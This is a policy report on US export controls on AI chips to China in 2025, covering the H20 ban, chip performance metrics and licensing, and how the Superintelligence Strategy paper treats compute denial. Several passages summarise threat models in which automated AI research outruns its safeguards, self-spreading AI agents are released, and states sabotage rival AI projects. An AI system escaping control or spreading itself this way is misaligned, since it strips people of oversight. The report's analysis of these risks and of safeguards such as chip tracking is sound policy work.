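# US AI Chip Sales to China in 2025 and the Argument for Denying Compute to a Rival Superintelligence Project

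## AI chips, export controls and the reasons for them before 2025

US export controls, the legal limits on what companies may send abroad, began covering the best AI chips in October 2022. In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia, which dominates the AI chip market, from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with the controls. That summer the government allowed the sales again in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December it approved sales of the H200, a far stronger chip.

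The decisions mattered to people who think that compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, largely determines who leads in AI. Some of them also think that a state with enough compute might be the first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and that the US should therefore keep advanced chips away from China altogether. This policy of compute denial predates *Superintelligence Strategy*, the March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that commentators often tie it to. The details of the policy depend on what the chips do.

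### Training, inference and the limits of a chip

An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies those weights by numbers that represent the user's text, adds the results, and repeats this many times. An AI chip has thousands of small circuits that do this arithmetic in parallel, and fast memory beside them that holds the weights.

Training means finding good weights for a model by adjusting them repeatedly using an enormous amount of text and other data. Inference means running the finished model. Both use the same chips but put the heaviest load on different parts of them.

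In training, the chip works on thousands of pieces of text at once. It fetches a weight from memory and uses it for all of them, so arithmetic takes most of the time and processing speed tends to determine how long training takes. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the think tank CNAS, cites an estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, a model that the company xAI trained on a cluster of 200,000 Nvidia chips. If all 200,000 had been H100s (Nvidia's leading chip of 2022) running at their theoretical peak, training would have taken about 37 days. The same number of H20s would have needed about 250 days. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, but the ratio gives a fair idea of how much slower the H20 is for training.

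Inference is different because a language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the one before. For every new token, the chip has to fetch the weights again, and for a single user it does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight. The processor therefore spends most of its time waiting for data. Vultr's *Hardware Overview*, a cloud company's guide to its servers, describes this stage of inference as limited mainly by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory.

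A model with 30 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 60 gigabytes. If it uses every weight for every token, an H100 needs about 18 milliseconds per token to fetch the weights from memory and less than a tenth of a millisecond for the arithmetic. An H20 needs 15 milliseconds to fetch them and about 0.4 for the arithmetic. So for one user the H20 is roughly a fifth faster, even though its processor is nearly seven times slower. When Nvidia was preparing its new chips for China, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported that one of them ran large language models over 20 percent faster than the H100.

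That advantage shrinks as a chip serves more people. An operator can process many requests together, using each fetched weight for all of them, until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. By the same simple estimate, this happens at around 37 simultaneous requests on the H20 and around 295 on the H100. Memory size also matters because each request in progress takes up space. The H200 has the same processor speed as the H100 and 1.4 times the memory bandwidth, yet Nvidia advertises 1.9 times the output on one 70-billion-weight model. In that comparison, the H200's larger memory had room for 32 requests at once, compared with 8 on the H100.

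### How the US government measures a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, ranks chips by total processing performance. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines this as how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If a chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts. Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from changing a chip's rank just by quoting its speed on shorter numbers.

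Nvidia lists both the H100 and the H200 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", in which the chip skips weights that engineers have set to zero. BIS counts only dense arithmetic, in which nothing is skipped. *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, from the chip-rental company Spheron, puts the H100's dense speed at 989 trillion operations a second, half of Nvidia's listed figure.

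For the H20, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gave 296 trillion operations a second without naming a bit length. This fits the chip's speed on 8-bit numbers. The same article, drawing on Nvidia's specifications, had the H100 as 6.68 times faster, and 989 divided by 6.68 is 148. The two calculations are then:

H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

H200: 989 × 16 = 15,824

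| Chip | 16-bit speed, dense (trillion operations a second) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Total processing performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | about 2,370 |
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | about 15,800 |
| H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | about 15,800 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 180 | 8.0 | about 36,000 |

The H100 and H200 rows come from Nvidia's data sheets, with the speeds halved. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the Hopper chips in the other rows. Its speed is half of one eighth of Nvidia's total for an eight-chip board, and its memory figures are one eighth of Nvidia's figures for an eight-chip server. TweakTown and Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* list the same memory for the H20.

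The H200 scores almost seven times as high as the H20 on the official measure, but has only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. The H20 also has more memory bandwidth than the H100. Much of the later argument about the H20 is over which of these measures is important.

### How an export licence works

American law does not ban the export of AI chips as such. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, and each entry sets technical limits and names the destinations to which they apply. The entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090. A company that wants to ship a chip compares its specifications with the entry. If the chip falls below the limits, the company can normally ship it without asking anyone, provided that the buyer and the intended use raise no separate problem. (BIS also keeps an Entity List of named foreign organisations that face tighter rules.)

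If the chip exceeds the limits, the company has to apply for a licence. BIS reviews applications under a policy it publishes in advance. An applicant can expect approval under a "presumption of approval" and refusal under a "presumption of denial" unless its case is unusually strong. Case-by-case review lies between the two and gives officials the most discretion. A change in this policy can open or close a market even if the technical limits stay the same.

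Nvidia designs its chips in the US but has them made abroad, mostly by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates exports of these chips through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US licensing requirements to certain foreign-made goods that depend on US technology or software.

BIS can also impose controls quickly. It released the first AI chip controls on 7 October 2022, and the control list entry for the chips took effect two weeks later, before the public could comment. When companies complained about the speed, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

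### The controls of 2022 and 2023

In 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which required a licence to export a chip to China if it had a processing score of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score was an earlier version of total processing performance. The data-rate threshold was aimed at large clusters, where thousands of chips must constantly share results. BIS would deny most applications by default. The rule also restricted machines for making advanced chips, so that China could not easily make the chips it could no longer buy.

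The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could comply by designing a chip that didn't meet one of them. It sold China the A800, which kept the processing speed of the earlier A100 but cut the link between chips to 400 gigabytes a second. The slower link did little to reduce what a single chip could do.

A year later BIS reported that chips outside the original limits could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. Its October 2023 rule dropped the test for links between chips and required a licence to export to China any data-centre chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more.

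With a limit on total processing performance alone, a buyer could have replaced one barred chip with three smaller ones rated 1,600 each. BIS therefore added performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip rated 1,600 or more now needed a licence if its performance density was 5.92 or higher.

A second, lower band had a lighter procedure. It covered data-centre chips with a density under 5.92 and either a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. A seller could notify BIS of a planned shipment to China and go ahead if officials raised no objection within 25 days.

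In the 2023 rule, BIS also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, because it had seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. BIS did not decide what to do about Chinese customers who rent computing power over the internet, and asked cloud companies for comments on the issue.

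Nvidia designed the H20 around these thresholds, "perfectly straddling the line" in the words of SemiAnalysis. The chip's score of 2,368 is just over one percent below the 2,400 limit. Its density, which TweakTown put at 2.9 against 19.4 for the H100, is below the 3.2 limit. (TweakTown labelled the unit wrongly, but the figures fit the official formula.) Dividing score by density gives an area of about 816 square millimetres for both chips. The H20 is in effect an H100-sized chip with most of its computing power removed, and its large area keeps the density down. It needed neither a licence under the chip entry nor the 25-day notice.

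Neither rule limited the memory bandwidth of an AI chip. The 2022 test for data links expressly excluded traffic to a chip's working memory, and the 2023 formulas have no memory term. This fit BIS's aim, since it wrote the 2023 limits to catch chips useful for training. But inference became more important afterwards. Egan describes how "reasoning" models, such as OpenAI's o series, generate long chains of intermediate text before they answer, so using more computing power at that stage improves their results. Selling China a chip that was poor at training but good at inference was therefore a bigger concession by 2025 than it had been in 2023.

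### Why officials wanted the controls

*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), delivered three weeks before the first rule, contains the plainest official statement of the aim. Sullivan, who advised President Biden, said the US had previously followed a "sliding scale" approach, trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He thought this was no longer enough for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (AI chips are logic chips). For these, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

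BIS gave narrower reasons in its rules. In 2022 it wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to modernise its military, to design weapons, including nuclear ones, and to monitor its own citizens. It treated AI as a means to those ends. In the 2023 rule, BIS tied the chips more closely to AI, warning that the most advanced models, trained on such chips, could improve weapons design, cyber attacks and the speed of military decisions.

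Sullivan said that advances in computing hardware were helping to drive discovery in virtually every scientific field, and he counted AI among the most important technologies. The more specific claim that officials acted because they expected chips to determine progress in AI comes from the historian Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, whom Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) quotes. Miller traces the 2022 controls mainly to the National Security Council, which had concluded that progress in AI would depend on advanced chips. He attributes that conclusion to concern over "scaling laws", the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute. This fits Sullivan's speech well, but it is Miller's interpretation of officials' motives, which they did not state in the rule.

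Chip controls rest on the premise that advanced AI depends on large amounts of compute. Egan reports that the compute behind notable models has doubled about every five and a half months, which supports this premise. She also reports that better methods halve the compute needed for any given level of ability about every eight months. Chip controls can therefore make it harder for China to lead, or to run AI on a large scale, but they do much less to stop it from reaching a level that American companies passed a year or two earlier. Egan's case for concentrating on chips is partly practical, since physical objects from a narrow supply chain are easier to control than ideas.

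From the start, the controls faced the objection that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the market American companies left. A member of Congress passed on this warning from a constituent, and BIS replied that it shared the concern about putting US firms at a disadvantage and intended to keep its controls as focused as possible. Supporters of selling chips to China raised the same concern in 2025.

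The case for these controls did not depend on the Strategy, which appeared about two and a half years after Sullivan spoke, or on superintelligence. The word is absent from his speech and from the reasons BIS gave for the two rules. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary, if powerful, military and economic technology could accept Sullivan's argument in full. His standard is also stricter than the old sliding scale, under which a chip a generation behind the best was reasonable to sell to a rival. If the aim is the largest possible lead, a chip's age does not justify selling it, and the decision should depend on how much the sale would help the rival catch up.

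## What the Superintelligence Strategy says about chips, rivals and terrorists

Sullivan wanted to hold rivals back by limiting which chips they could buy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes stopping a rival's bid for superintelligence mainly by threatening to sabotage it. It also calls for strict controls on AI chips, but primarily to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states. The common claim that the Strategy made compute denial central to stopping China is therefore mostly wrong, although several passages give it some support.

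Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the AI data company Scale AI when the paper came out. Their plan has three parts, which they call deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. They reject three approaches others had proposed: leaving AI and its chips unrestricted, agreeing to a voluntary pause, and having one country race to superintelligence so that it can dominate the rest.

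### Deterring a rival state

Superintelligence Strategy describes a danger that begins with an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation designs the next without human help. The paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the human pace. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and the process might end in superintelligence.

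Other states would have two reasons to fear such a project. The state running it might lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Or it might keep control and use the AI to develop a "superweapon", such as a way to locate every nuclear submarine or an effective missile defence, and its rivals' nuclear weapons would then no longer protect them. Hendrycks and colleagues think that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than wait to see which happened. Since every great power can expect this, none has much to gain from starting one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

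A state would begin by spying on the developer's staff and messages. It might then steal the model's weights, tamper with the training data or make chips fail more often than usual. Training runs are unpredictable, so some of this damage could look accidental. If that didn't work, the state could openly attack cooling systems and power plants with cyberweapons, then fire missiles at data centres, and finally threaten assets unrelated to AI. Superintelligence Strategy says missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

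Superintelligence Strategy also questions whether a state could protect its project. A data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff would still be a danger.

MAIM applies to the US as much as to China, and the bid for superintelligence that the paper discusses most is American. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues object that China would spot the site by satellite and would not wait for the project to succeed. They don't want the US to respond to the fear of a Chinese superintelligence by building one first. "Rather than try to be the only state with capable AIs", they write, superpowers can compete in other areas, such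 as making chips and drones. They expect the standoff to end eventually, with several countries supervising a slow move to superintelligence and sharing the benefits.

Chips are mostly targets in MAIM. Saboteurs might damage the chips or the factories that make them. A government that relies on sabotage doesn't need to stop its rival from buying chips, as long as it can find out where the chips are running and interrupt them.

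The authors deny that they are calling for attacks. They present MAIM as a description of the position great powers are already in, and recommend ways to make it safer, such as building data centres far from cities and agreeing to inspections. About two weeks after publication, Hendrycks was more cautious. In a Lawfare podcast interview on 20 March, published as Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), he said he was describing where the world might be later and wasn't claiming that China already thought in these terms. This matters for chip policy because a threat cannot deter a government that has never considered it. Someone who accepts the logic of MAIM could still want chip controls as a precaution in the meantime, but the authors don't make that argument.

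### Limiting what rogue actors can do

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence to constrain the intent of great powers. It describes rogue actors as too unpredictable to deter and proposes limiting their capabilities instead. It predicts that great powers will cooperate on this, since terrorists with an engineered virus would threaten Beijing as well as Washington.

Nonproliferation also supports MAIM. An extremist group or rogue regime with a large stock of chips might ignore threats that would restrain a great power. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want to prevent smuggling, partly so that decisions about dangerous AI stay with "more responsible states". They don't list those states, but they recommend that several have AI that could be turned into a weapon, and they would hardly need MAIM if only the US and its allies had such AI.

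The Superintelligence Strategy applies the same reasoning to model weights. It says AI companies should protect weights well enough to stop well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees, but considers it implausible to keep out the best foreign intelligence services. Security that strong could take years, it argues, and would drive away talent, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. The paper treats the public release of weights that could help someone build a bioweapon as a greater concern than theft by a rival superpower.

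Competitiveness is about national strength. The authors want governments to bring AI into the armed forces, build chip factories at home, make immigration easier for AI scientists and write laws for AI agents. A table near the end of the paper pairs six threats with the part of the plan that answers each. Here it is with a short explanation of each threat added:

| Threat | What it means | Response in the Strategy |
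|---|---|---|
| Shifting basis of power | Economic strength comes to depend on how many AI chips a country has | Competitiveness (domestic chip manufacturing) |
| Destabilising superweapons | AI finds weapons or defences that upset the military balance | Deterrence (MAIM) |
| Terrorism | AI helps small groups make bioweapons or attack power grids | Nonproliferation |
| Unleashed AI agents | Someone releases a capable AI that spreads by itself | Nonproliferation |
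| Erosion of control | People depend on AI so much that they can no longer overrule it | Competitiveness (forecasts and duties of loyalty for AI) |
| Loss of recursion control | Automated AI research outruns its safeguards | Deterrence (MAIM) |

A rival's bid for superintelligence would bring the threats of superweapons and of losing control of the intelligence recursion, and Superintelligence Strategy proposes MAIM as the response to both. The table mentions chips by name only in its first row, which recommends making more of them at home. It does not list withholding chips from a rival as a response.

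An appendix lists ways to measure progress. The measure for deterrence is the number of undisclosed software flaws that a state could use to disable a major AI project. For compute security, it is the number of high-end AI chips whose location is unknown. The measures for economic strength are the percentage of high-end chips made domestically and the share of GDP that comes from AI.

The compute security measure counts chips whose location is unknown, while a supporter of compute denial would want to count all the advanced chips that China obtains. If smugglers brought 1,000 advanced chips into China and Nvidia sold another 1,000 to a Chinese cloud company under a licence, with full records and regular inspections, the first count would rise by only the 1,000 smuggled chips, while the second would rise by 2,000.

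### How compute security would work

Superintelligence Strategy proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, keeping track of them and keeping them out of the wrong hands. Like Egan, it argues that chips are easier to control than ideas. As evidence that limiting compute would limit what rogue actors can do, it cites a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute behind a model and its performance on standard tests.

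Under the Superintelligence Strategy's proposal, a company selling high-end chips would first apply for a licence from an office such as BIS, naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record might earn an exemption if they reported every resale or move. In one respect this is stricter than the 2023 rule, which let Nvidia ship the H20 to China without a licence and so without a licence record. However, the Superintelligence Strategy doesn't define "high-end", so it is hard to say whether the proposal would have covered the H20.

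Inspectors would then compare the records with the chips on site. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras like those already used in nuclear verification could confirm that the chips were still there. The authors think satellite images would easily expose large undeclared data centres. A company caught with unauthorised chips could face fines, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments.

Governments could also have chips report information such as their location. Much of this would need only new firmware, the basic software that runs closest to the hardware, because chips such as the H100 already have security features for corporate customers. A chip can be located by timing signals. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, and no signal can go faster. If a chip answers a message from a known landmark within a thousandth of a second, it can be at most 150 kilometres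 away, since the signal had to travel there and back. Superintelligence Strategy expects that using several landmarks would locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to tell which country it is in. A chip in an unauthorised country could then switch itself off.

Under remote authorisation, a chip would need a new cryptographic signature at regular intervals to keep working. It would also have to prove that nobody had tampered with it and that its licence was still valid. Superintelligence Strategy compares this to remotely disabling a stolen iPhone. A smuggler might still get the chip across a border, but it would soon stop working.

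Governments could also restrict what a chip does. It might connect only to an approved list of other chips, which would make it harder to assemble a large cluster in secret, or it might need permission to switch from inference to training. Superintelligence Strategy says such limits could prevent unauthorised growth in computing power that leads to "destabilizing AI advancements outside of established agreements". This is the closest the paper comes to proposing compute security against a rival's bid for superintelligence, but the word "agreements" suggests limits that states have accepted rather than one state cutting off another's supply.

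When an owner retires a chip, officials would verify that it was out of use. Otherwise the owner could declare it broken and sell it secretly. Old chips remain worth controlling because, as Egan reported, better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, but don't expect to eliminate them. They see the firmware features as an addition to export controls. Much of the system would be harder to run in China than in a friendly country, since American inspectors could enter a Chinese data centre only with Beijing's consent. Geolocation and remote authorisation would matter more there because they don't require a visit.

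In its newsletter summary of *Superintelligence Strategy*, the Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks's own organisation, describes compute security as tracking high-end chips, monitoring shipments and preventing smuggling to "unauthorized groups". That phrase could cover a Chinese company barred under US law, but the Center introduces the measures as a way to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other non-state actors.

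### China's own chips

The Superintelligence Strategy ends its discussion of compute security by suggesting that if the US treats advanced chips like fissile material, it may encourage China to do the same. It also recommends "urging China to safeguard its AI chips", and compares this to the American interest in having Russia keep track of its nuclear material. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the US started the Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped contain the threat from poorly guarded uranium and chemical weapons in Russia.

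In giving this advice, Hendrycks and colleagues assume that China has advanced AI chips and will continue to have them. They worry that China might lose control of the chips, whereas someone who wanted to deny China compute would see the chips themselves as the problem.

The passage is good evidence that the authors expected China to have some advanced chips, but little evidence of how many more they would let American companies sell it. The US could want Russia to guard its uranium without offering to supply any, and China's chips might be ones it had made itself or bought before the controls.

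### Passages that favour denying chips to China

*Superintelligence Strategy* comes closest to discussing chip sales directly when it rejects the "hands-off" strategy. It says supporters of this strategy oppose export controls and think American companies should sell chips "to whoever can pay, including adversaries". Hendrycks and colleagues call the strategy "neither a credible nor a coherent" one for national security. They are judging a set of policies that also includes no mandatory testing and the open release of advanced model weights. A government could reject selling to everyone and still allow some licensed sales to China. Still, the passage is hard to read as neutral about selling to adversaries, and China is the only one it names.

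The Superintelligence Strategy's example of smuggling also involves China. A facility in Singapore buys chips under a valid licence and then illegally reroutes them to China. Inspectors would discover that the chips had left their declared location. The choice of China suggests that terrorists aren't the only concern, and the example assumes that the US restricts sales to China and that officials should enforce the restrictions. But the paper uses the example to explain why inspections are needed, and the paragraph ends with the danger of compute reaching "groups that could threaten security". It doesn't say whether the restrictions on China should be tighter or looser.

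Superintelligence Strategy says in its chapter on competitiveness that the West has "a decisive AI chip advantage" but depends on Taiwan for the most advanced chips. If China invaded Taiwan, the West would lose that supply. China has been spending heavily on its own chip industry, so the advantage could then pass to China, which might become "a unipolar force". The paper also predicts that a country's economic power will depend partly on how many AI chips it can use.

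Superintelligence Strategy recommends subsidising chip factories in Western countries, which would protect the advantage against an invasion but wouldn't settle how much of the output to sell to China. Each sale gives China more of what confers the advantage, which naturally suggests that the US should be careful about selling chips there, but the paper doesn't say so. It also argues elsewhere that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", so it isn't obvious how large an advantage it would recommend the West keep.

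The discussion of chip factories ends by announcing "a restrictive rather than constructive AI chip strategy". But the next heading is about immigration for AI scientists, and the rest of the chapter contains no restrictive chip strategy.

Another hint is that the figure on competitiveness in the paper's first version includes "export controls". The Strategy describes competitiveness as improving a country's power relative to other states, so controls listed there can hardly be aimed only at terrorists. This may be the best textual evidence for reading the Strategy as an argument for denying chips to China, but it is a label in a figure, and the full discussion of export controls is in the chapter on nonproliferation.

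Two other changes in the second version bear on China. It adds a definition of rogue actors as "terrorist groups and small pariah states", and the word "small" makes it clear that China is not one of them. In the original executive summary, states preventively sabotaged competing AI projects. In the revised one, they may *threaten* to sabotage *destabilising* projects as a deterrent. Both changes make it clearer that threats are meant for great powers and chip controls for rogue actors.

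### What Hendrycks has said outside the paper

When Hendrycks introduced Superintelligence Strategy in March 2025, he distinguished between denying compute to terrorists and preventing powerful states from acquiring or using it. He wrote that denying it to powerful states was worth considering, but that the paper focused on rogue states and non-state actors. Compute denial was therefore not the paper's main answer to China, though Hendrycks was not against it.

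Hendrycks made a similar argument in the podcast interview, telling Frazier and colleagues that competition between the US and China had become much closer and that neither country could count on a substantial lead. He suggested that they compete in making AI chips, robots and drones instead of racing to be first to superintelligence. A country could compete in making chips whether or not it sold them to the other.

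Both statements came before the government stopped H20 sales in April 2025. Hendrycks has said little on the record about the H20 and H200 decisions, and his remarks can't be taken as the views of Schmidt or Wang.

### Four tests for the 2025 decisions

The text supports some criticisms of the chip sales better than others. Four questions help to keep them apart.

1. **Are the chips tracked?** This test comes straight from the Strategy. To pass it, the US would need to know which Chinese buyers received the chips and be able to check later that the chips were still where the buyers said. A licence that names the customer is a start, but without inspections or geolocation the record could soon be out of date. A ban doesn't guarantee a pass either, because smuggled chips are the ones most likely to disappear from the records.

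2. **Are the chips kept from rogue actors?** This also comes from the Strategy. A large Chinese technology company is not a terrorist group or a small pariah state, so a sale to one doesn't fail by itself. It would fail if the buyer passed the chips on, and perhaps also if it rented them over the internet to customers it hadn't checked, since the authors want chips to serve "legitimate actors for legitimate purposes".

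3. **Is the Western chip advantage preserved?** The Strategy provides the goal, but its authors pursue it by building factories. Using the same goal to judge sales is a reasonable extension, and supporters of compute denial make it. The authors give no figure for how large the advantage must be to count as decisive. One has to compare the chips China would gain with those that it and the West already have or could make, and a sale might shrink the lead considerably without ending it.

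4. **Is China denied the compute for a rival bid?** This test belongs to the wider argument for compute denial. IFP's *The H20 Problem*, an analysis from the think tank Institute for Progress, is a good example of the reasoning. IFP considers it an avoidable security risk to let China develop frontier AI on cutting-edge chips. It treats as a failure the fact that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained leading models on American chips that it had bought legally, before restrictions caught up. Under the Strategy's compute security, a legal sale to a known company is no failure if officials can keep track of the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues would deal with a rival bid through MAIM, so a chip sale can fail this test without contradicting their plan. How much such a failure matters depends partly on timing. In its February 2026 commentary, Brookings argued that the critics' concerns about chip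 sales hinge on whether superintelligence is imminent.

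## The April 2025 ban on the H20

On 9 April 2025, about a month after the Strategy came out, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future". Nvidia told investors the next day in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing American companies use to announce major events.

The license requirement also applied to Hong Kong, Macau and the other countries in BIS's group D:5, which are under US arms embargoes. Sellers also needed a license to supply companies headquartered in any of these places, wherever those companies operated. Nvidia's American competitor AMD faced the same restriction on its MI308 chip, as Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

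Nvidia could still apply for licences to sell the H20 in China, so the April 2025 restriction was not strictly a ban. But on Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 28 May, its then chief executive Jensen Huang called it a ban and said it had ended the company's business selling Hopper data-centre chips in China.

### What it cost Nvidia

In the April filing, Nvidia warned of charges of up to about $5.5 billion for H20 stock and parts that it had bought or promised to buy and no longer expected to sell. The government had allowed no grace period for selling the stock, and the H20 had no market outside China. Nvidia eventually booked a smaller charge of $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2025).

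Nvidia also lost sales. It sold $4.6 billion of H20s between late January and 9 April, but couldn't ship another $2.5 billion before the quarter ended. Without the restriction, the H20 would have brought in about 15 percent of the company's revenue that quarter. Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion more in H20 sales the next quarter. It could afford these losses, since its total revenue in the quarter when the ban began still grew 12 percent from the quarter before, mostly because of demand for Blackwell chips elsewhere.

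### Why the government restricted a chip it had allowed

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay under the 2023 limits on total processing performance and performance density. The April notice used two measures that the 2023 rule had not limited, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth (how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips). It covered the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20 on either measure or a combination of the two.

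The new criteria left Nvidia little room to design another compliant chip. Cutting the H20's processing power further would no longer make it compliant. Nvidia would have had to slow the chip's memory or links, and fast memory was the main reason to buy an H20. Huang told investors that Nvidia could not "reduce Hopper further to comply".

Memory bandwidth had become more important as reasoning models spread. An H20 can run the 30-billion-weight model from the earlier example for one user at about 15 milliseconds per token, so a direct answer of 500 tokens takes 7.5 seconds. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the user waits five minutes on an H20 and six on an H100. Huang said on the May call that reasoning could require hundreds to thousands of times more tokens per task. He was explaining why customers would need more Nvidia chips, but the increase in tokens also made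 the H20 more useful to China.

The government gave Nvidia a narrower reason, the risk that the chips might "be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". This risk explains the concern about interconnect bandwidth particularly well, because a supercomputer needs thousands of chips working on one problem. It also fits BIS's position in 2022, when the agency linked Chinese supercomputers to the design of nuclear weapons. Nvidia did not mention reasoning models or superintelligence in its account of the notice.

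In *AI and the American Dream*, written testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) explains the ban as critics of the H20 usually do, saying that the chip's memory bandwidth made it useful for running AI on a large scale. Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, supports strict controls and was writing more than a year after the decision. The government used memory bandwidth as a criterion, which suggests he is at least partly right, although a supercomputer can also benefit from fast memory.

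### Were Chinese companies short of chips?

Feith also reports that leaders of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as the major constraint on their AI ambitions. These statements are better evidence than an American official's opinion, because executives don't usually like to admit a weakness to customers and investors. But they might exaggerate the shortage to win help from Beijing or to explain why a product is late. Complaints about advanced chips in general also don't show how much of the shortage the H20 could relieve.

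In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that competed with leading American ones. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), an essay critical of the controls, argues that either DeepSeek managed without restricted American chips, so China doesn't need them, or it obtained them anyway, so the controls don't work. A US House committee concluded that DeepSeek had bought Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore.

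But the controls could have slowed DeepSeek without stopping it. A company might have enough chips to train one excellent model but too few to run many experiments or serve hundreds of millions of users. It might also have obtained some restricted chips, but far fewer than it wanted. R1 is good evidence that the controls hadn't kept China out of advanced AI by early 2025, but much weaker evidence on whether another few billion dollars' worth of H20s would have helped.

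### The end of the diffusion rule

A month after restricting the H20, the Trump administration abandoned the AI diffusion rule, a much broader set of controls that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule would have required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for favoured buyers, and capped the quantities that most countries could receive. It would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The rule's chip limits would have covered the H200 and Blackwell chips but not the H20.

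Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the administration announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, promised to share AI with trusted countries while "keeping the technology out of the hands of our adversaries".

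On that view, restricting a weak chip for China was consistent with easing controls on stronger ones for most of the world. But chips sold to other countries can end up serving Chinese companies, and the way BIS dropped the diffusion rule made this harder to prevent.

Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere outside the US. For the strongest chips, the diffusion rule moved this requirement into its new worldwide licensing system. When BIS stopped enforcing that system, it was unclear whether the older requirement still applied. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, might appear free to buy Blackwell servers.

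BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the 2023 requirement had remained in force. Some sellers may have thought otherwise for the previous year. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* relayed a claim that Chinese-owned subsidiaries had bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips in this way. If so, the gap could easily have mattered more than the H20 ban, because a B200 has about 15 times the H20's total processing performance and twice its memory bandwidth. The April notice explicitly covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so for a time the rules on selling them H20s were clearer than those for Blackwell chips.

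The diffusion rule's legal status also remained uncertain. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, decided that BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the rule was itself a rule that BIS had to submit to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected the decision to have little practical effect because the GAO can't force BIS to enforce anything. BIS didn't formally repeal the diffusion rule until late 2026, as Gayed (2026) reported in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

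### The guidance on Huawei's chips

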